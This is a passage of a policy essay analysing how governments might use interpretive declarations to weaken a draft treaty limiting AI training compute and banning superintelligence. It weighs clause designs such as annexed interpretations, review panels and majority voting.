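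The draft also controls hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI. Any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A Coalition Technical Body would supervise all this under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

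Suppose the final treaty also forbids reservations to its articles and annexes, as the test-ban treaty does. The ban should cover the annexes because Scher and colleagues expect that negotiators might move many of the numbers there from the main text. If the treaty instead had a clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state could make a reservation to a training limit in an annex and argue that it was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

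Governments would have an unusually strong motive to get around the no-reservations clause, because a government that dislikes one limit would lose a great deal by staying out of the treaty. Article I denies non-parties the right to own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence.

### Six invented declarations

No government has made any of the statements below. All six are invented, as are the clauses that might answer them.

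| Invented declaration | Probable classification | Invented clause in reply |
|---|---|---|
| "We understand 'artificial superintelligence' to mean only a system proven able to destroy humanity." | Disguised reservation | "A party shall treat a system as superintelligence if there are reasonable grounds to believe it has this ability." |
| "We understand each trial in a search for training settings to be a separate training run." | Disguised reservation under this draft | "The operations in all trials of a search count together." |
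| "We understand the capacity of a group of chips to mean its average use." | Disguised reservation | "Capacity means the rated maximum of all the chips, whether or not they are in use." |
| "We understand the agreement not to apply to military systems." | Disguised reservation | "This agreement applies to armed forces and intelligence agencies." |
| "We will admit inspectors subject to our domestic law." | Unclear, so presumed not to be a reservation | "A party may not use its domestic law to refuse or delay an inspection." |
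| "We understand revised definitions to bind us only with our consent." | Depends on which state makes it | "By joining, each party accepts revisions adopted under Article III." |

### Proof that a system is superintelligent

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The invented declaration makes proof of that ability part of the definition. This goes further than requiring evidence before accusing a government of building such a system, which a government could fairly ask for. Under the declaration, an untested system would fall outside the ban however capable it was, and the only conclusive test would be to let it destroy humanity.

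The declaration also conflicts with two other provisions. The duty not to "seek to develop" superintelligence applies before any such system exists. Article II also requires parties to assume that another party aims to create superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without authorisation, and the declaration would reverse that presumption. The declaration is therefore a disguised reservation. A declaration that parties should judge a system's abilities "on the best available evidence" would be an ordinary interpretation.

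The declaring state would gain less than it might hope, because the limit of 10^24 operations applies whether or not the result is superintelligent. It would gain most if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with far less computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen and would make enforcement much harder. The state could then stay below every numerical limit and point out that nobody had proved anything about its system.

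A "reasonable grounds" test would counter the declaration, but governments could dispute what is reasonable. Negotiators could narrow that dispute by listing the AI abilities that count as warning signs and agreeing how to test for them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries would share testing methods through their dialogue, which might eventually produce such a list.

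Officials from different countries may read the word "superintelligence" differently. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said that both countries had agreed to the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese government's text on the dialogue, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. An American official accustomed to the administration's term could take a ban on superintelligence to cover every AI system. A treaty should therefore define the word in full and state that national usage is irrelevant.

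### Counting the trials in a search

Before training a large model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how much the model changes after each error. They often test several combinations by training a separate model with each. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 trials of 10^23 operations each. The total is 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit, but if each trial counts as a separate training run, each run uses only a tenth of the limit.

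The draft handles this fairly well. Its definition of a training run expressly includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" (parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The whole search therefore counts as one run, with all its operations added together.

A government could reply that each trial also fits the definition, because each optimises one AI's parameters. It could add that the limit exists to stop any single model from becoming too capable, and that the best of the 20 models received only 10^23 operations. This is a decent argument about purpose, and it would probably be enough to make the declaration a genuine interpretation if the draft did not mention searches. But the draft does mention them, so the declaration would remove something the text expressly includes. A government could still interpret "large-scale", which the draft does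 not define, but it would struggle to call a search "small" when its total is 200 times the level at which monitoring starts.

The 20 trials would still need approval, because each is above 10^22 operations. A government that also wanted to avoid monitoring would make the trials smaller. A thousand trials of 9 × 10^21 operations would each stay below the monitored level but add up to 9 × 10^24, nine times the limit. The laboratory would learn which methods work best, which could make a later run, legal or secret, much more productive, although the trials would not give it one very large model.

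Adding up all the trials in a search would stop this, but it could be unclear where one search ends and another begins. A university might run thousands of small, unrelated experiments in a year. If the rule counted them together, the university would need approval for work that the treaty was never meant to restrict. Negotiators could count only trials that serve the same project, plus any earlier training that the final model inherits. Some governments would then presumably declare how they understand "project".

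### Counting chips by average use

Suppose a company owns 40 H100s and uses them at 40% of capacity on average. They would count as only 16 H100s (40 × 0.4) under the reading in the invented declaration. Monitoring begins only above 16, so the company could keep all 40 chips outside the monitored facilities.

The draft's phrase "aggregate effective computing capacity" unintentionally gives this reading some support, because in ordinary speech "effective" could mean the capacity someone actually uses. But the same definition bases a cluster's capacity on the sum of its chips' ratings. One of its examples of a covered cluster is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, with no mention of how busy those 24 chips are. The declaration therefore contradicts the text and is a disguised reservation.

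Going from 16 H100s to 40 would cut the time a laboratory needs to perform 10^24 operations from about five years to about two, if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

A government could gain more by averaging over a long period. If 192 H100s ran at full speed for one month and stood idle for the other eleven, their average use over the year would also be 16. In that month they could perform up to about 5 × 10^23 operations, fifty times the amount that requires monitoring.

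The average-use reading would also make the rule almost impossible to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and look up their ratings, but they would have to monitor the chips to learn how much a company uses them. The company would refuse, claiming that its average use was too low for monitoring to apply.

Negotiators could fix this by deleting "effective" and referring to the rated maximum of all the chips. Companies with idle hardware would then have to place it under monitoring, a modest burden for a firm that can afford more than 16 H100s.

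### Military systems

The declaration excluding military systems is the easiest to classify as a disguised reservation. Article I applies to each party, prohibits development "by any means" and makes no exception for armed forces. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, so governments know how to write such an exception when they agree on one. The declaration would let the state escape nearly the whole treaty, because it could transfer any forbidden project to its defence ministry.

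A narrower declaration could be sincere. The draft restricts training and research but allows continued use of existing AI, so a government might declare that its army may keep using its existing models. That would be a fair interpretation if any further training of those models stayed within the draft's limits.

Many governments would probably want the broader exclusion. At the autonomous weapons talks, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune. Even the modest commitment from the November summit is uncertain in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he described the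 limit as covering "major military actions". According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. None of these versions would require either country to limit the training of military systems.

A sentence applying the treaty to armed forces would make the law clear, but it would not persuade generals to admit foreign inspectors. Inspectors would need a way to check what the chips are doing without seeing military secrets. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could distinguish training a model from running an existing one. Until these work, the draft relies on inspectors with continuing physical access, which armed forces would find hard to accept. Some governments might refuse to join for this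 reason. If the treaty exempted armed forces to win these governments over, it would restrict mostly civilian companies.

### Inspections subject to domestic law

The declaration about domestic law could mean that inspectors must follow safety rules and that officials will obtain a search warrant before entering a private data centre. It could also mean that a court may keep the inspectors out. The wording fits both readings, so the declaration is not a reservation under the Guide's presumption for treaties that forbid reservations. Several governments responded more strictly to similar wording from Uruguay and Malaysia.

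A state could gain a lot from a short delay. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, can perform 10^24 operations in about three days. If a court took two weeks to decide whether inspectors could enter, the owner could finish four training runs of that size, copy the resulting models elsewhere and idle the chips before the inspectors arrived.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its verification annex lets the inspected state take account of its constitutional rules on property rights, searches and seizures, but still requires it to give the greatest access it can. If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. An AI treaty could copy this balance, set a time limit in hours, and require each state to have its warrant procedure ready before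 joining. Some delay would remain lawful, but this would be more realistic than the absolute clause in the table, which a government with strong constitutional protections might be unable to accept.

The United States and China might not need such a declaration. Under Article III of the draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

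### Revised definitions

The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, could propose changes to the draft's technical definitions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of covered chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each Council member would have a veto.

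If the United States declared that revised definitions bind it only with its consent, it would be describing the veto the draft gives it, except during the thirty days of an emergency change. If Brazil, which would not start with a seat on the Council, made the same declaration, it would be claiming a veto that the draft does not give it. The same wording would therefore be largely an interpretation when the United States used it but a disguised reservation when Brazil did.

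The answer would be different under another version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text published to accompany a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the members cannot reach consensus on a changed definition within 24 hours, they decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes would always be enough at the smallest valid meeting, even if the United States and China voted against the change. Under that version, every government that made the declaration would be asking for an exception.

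The exception would grow more valuable each year. As methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes looser in practice. If methods became ten times as efficient, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what had needed 10^25 when the treaty was made. The other parties might lower their limit to 10^23 in response, while the declaring state continued at 10^24.

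When France declared that amendments to the Latin American nuclear treaty would not bind it without its consent, it was largely repeating a general rule about amendments. A revision under Article III is different, because each party would accept the procedure in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simplified procedure for making technical changes to its annexes, and those changes bind every party. The parties used it in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

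The clause in the table would make this advance acceptance explicit. Many parliaments would hesitate to approve numbers they had not seen. Negotiators could reassure them by limiting how much a definition may change before states must ratify again, for example by allowing a tenfold change in a training limit. If rapid progress required a larger change, the treaty would depend on a slow round of ratifications when updates were most urgent.

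### Banning interpretive declarations

Better drafting rules out only the readings that somebody thought of beforehand. A more general solution is to forbid interpretive declarations as well as reservations. Guideline 3.5 of the Guide recognises that a treaty may do this, though few do. The 2012 association agreement between the European Union and six Central American states prohibits both unilateral reservations and interpretive declarations. Canada's 2001 free trade agreement with Costa Rica has a similar clause. Both are trade agreements with few parties, and a government that disputes the meaning of a provision can usually take the matter to arbitration.

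If the treaty also banned interpretive declarations, other parties would no longer need to decide whether most statements were honest interpretations or disguised reservations. They could reject the declaration about trials in a search in either case. The depositary could also refuse more statements, because recognizing that a statement interprets the treaty is easier than deciding whether it secretly modifies it. Some statements would still be borderline. The declaration about domestic law, for example, might count as information on how the state will carry out the treaty, which the ban would not clearly cover.

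The ban would also block useful declarations, such as Germany's on fusion research under the test-ban treaty. A government might want to state that an AI treaty does not restrict ordinary weather forecasting on large computers. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers, so governments would probably want to make harmless clarifications like this.

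A more serious problem with a ban is that governments would still disagree, but without telling each other. They could not send an interpretation to the depositary, but they could still put one in a statute, as Canada did for landmines, in a classified instruction, or in testimony to a legislature, as the United States did for nuclear sharing. Under an AI treaty, a government might not learn that a rival counts each trial separately until the rival had finished the search, whereas even a bad declaration would have given warning.

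Negotiators could get much of this information in other ways. They could ask every government to submit its intended readings while the wording can still be changed. They could also require each party to report regularly how it counts operations and chips. These reports would have no special weight in interpreting the treaty, but they would show where the parties' methods differ.

Banning understandings might also keep the most important states out of the treaty. The US Senate often attaches understandings when it approves a treaty. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the president to inform the other parties that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations despite the Convention's ban on them, so it would probably resist a clause that forbids even interpretations. Most treaties can work without one particular state, but Scher and colleagues consider any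 agreement on advanced AI unworkable without both the United States and China.

### Allowing declarations with limits

A milder clause could copy Article 310 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which permits declarations only when a state signs or joins, and only if they do not purport to exclude or modify the treaty's effect. The limit on timing would be more useful in an AI treaty than in the Convention, because a laboratory may invent a new training method several years after its government joins, and the government could not then file a declaration that the method is not "training".

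The same restriction would hinder an honest government that wanted to explain how it would treat the new method. The clause would also leave open who decides whether a declaration modifies the treaty. It would add little protection against the declaration on military systems, because the no-reservations clause already forbids that declaration. Nor would it resolve the doubt about domestic law.

Negotiators could strengthen the clause by reversing the Guide's presumption, for instance by providing that a declaration has no effect unless the state making it shows that it leaves every obligation intact. A state that wrote a vague declaration would then have to clarify it or lose its effect. This rule seems worth including because an honest government can usually explain its declaration in a paragraph, though someone would still have to judge the explanation.

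### Agreed interpretations in an annex

The negotiators could write a shared list of interpretations instead of waiting for national declarations. The negotiators of the 1976 convention that bans altering the environment as a weapon if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" did this. Their recorded understandings define "widespread" as covering an area of several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as lasting for months, or about a season. Those understandings are only part of the negotiating record. An AI treaty could put its interpretations in an annex, which would make them part of the treaty and bring them under the ban on reservations.

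Worked examples in the annex would be especially useful. They could state that 20 trials of 10^23 operations in one search count as 2 × 10^24 operations, and that 40 H100s count as 40 however much they are used. A government that had accepted this arithmetic could hardly claim to understand the limits differently.

But states can also dispute an agreed interpretation. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences came with an agreed statement about future systems "based on other physical principles". In 1985 the Reagan administration relied on that statement to argue that the two countries could develop and test space-based defences such as lasers, which the treaty had seemed to prohibit. If an interpretation lists examples, a state can also argue that anything not listed is allowed.

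The annex's definitions would become outdated quickly. The draft measures chips against the H100 and counts operations in a particular number format, and engineers may abandon both. The draft allows for a change of format by counting either the equivalent operations in its chosen format or the total operations performed, whichever is higher. Other changes would require revising the annex through the procedure that the declaration about revised definitions tries to avoid.

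Agreeing on the list would also take time. Diplomats at the Geneva talks told reporters that negotiators had spent hours overnight on a handful of words, in a forum where all 128 parties must agree. Ambiguity sometimes makes a treaty possible, as it did with "transfer" in the NPT. If the United States and China privately disagree about military systems, demanding an agreed interpretation might end the negotiations. For a limit on advanced AI, that would often be better than a treaty under which each side restrains itself in reliance on a promise the other has not made. For a less central term, such as "large-scale", clarity would probably not justify losing the treaty.

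### A body that rules by a deadline

A treaty could also appoint someone to rule on each declaration soon after a state makes it. For example, a panel of lawyers and engineers could have 30 days to give a provisional view and 90 days to give a final one. The declaring state would follow the provisional view until the final one. If the panel rejected the declaration, the state would have to withdraw it or leave the treaty through the ordinary procedure. If the panel missed its deadline, the declaration would have no effect, so that nobody could gain by delaying the decision.

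The provisional view matters because a large cluster can complete a forbidden run quickly. Ninety days is fast for international law, but in that time 10,000 H100s could perform about 30 runs of 10^24 operations each.

A ruling would also make states less likely to act on their own. Article XII of the draft provides for "Protective Actions", and Article XI sets up a dispute process to keep parties from resorting to them unnecessarily. If a government thinks a rival's declaration on military systems announces an intention to cheat, it may not wait through years of diplomatic notes before acting.

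The Technical Body in the draft could not do this job as it stands, because each member of the Executive Council may veto its decisions. The United States or China could therefore block a ruling on its own declaration. The panel would have to be independent of the Council, or the state that made the declaration would have to abstain.

Strong governments would dislike either arrangement because they would be giving foreigners the final say over the limits of their own military and commercial research, and they might prefer to stay out of the treaty. Weaker governments might suspect that the panel would approve whatever the United States and China wanted. The panel could also make an honest mistake. If it approved the reading about trials, every party could use that reading, much as Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty gives all parties the same latitude in joint operations.

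A legal adviser who expects the panel to rule against a declaration may also tell the government not to submit one and to follow its preferred reading quietly. The panel should therefore be able to rule on a party's practice and annual reports as well as its formal declarations, and any party should be able to ask it a question.

### Majority decisions on meaning

The parties could instead decide disputed meanings themselves. The states that voted against the 2021 decision on aerosolised chemicals can deny that it binds them, because the parties lacked clear authority to adopt binding interpretations. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by expressly giving its members that authority and stating the majority required. The agreement establishing the World Trade Organization lets its members adopt such interpretations by a three-quarters majority, but forbids them from using this power to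 bypass the rules on amendments. They have apparently never used it, partly because the organisation prefers consensus.

That restriction is hard to apply in borderline cases. A majority that decided 40 half-idle H100s count as 40 would be confirming what the draft already provides, but deciding that ordinary use of a finished model counts as "training" would change the treaty. In cases between these, the outvoted government could accuse the majority of a disguised amendment, as Russia did in 2021.

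The draft partly avoids the problem because its institutions may change definitions as well as interpret them. If a government claimed that each trial was a separate run, the Technical Body could propose a new definition without deciding whether the old one allowed the claim. This would rule out the claim in future but would not settle whether earlier searches had broken the treaty. The new definition would also have to go through the ordinary procedure, because the Director-General's emergency powers cover the size of the training limits but not the definition of a training run. The Director-General could lower the limit to 10^23 for thirty days, but if the 20 trials counted separately, none of them would exceed it, and the lower limit would restrict every laboratory that had been counting correctly.

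Participation and effectiveness conflict most over the voting rule. With a veto, the United States and China could each join knowing that nobody else could redefine its obligations, but each could also protect its own doubtful reading indefinitely. With the simple majority in the parallel version, six governments might rewrite a definition in a day, which neither power would be likely to accept. A compromise would require a large majority that includes both powers to change a definition, but would bar the declaring state from voting on whether its own statement is compatible with the existing text. Both powers could then still block new obligations and would lose only the power to judge their own exceptions.
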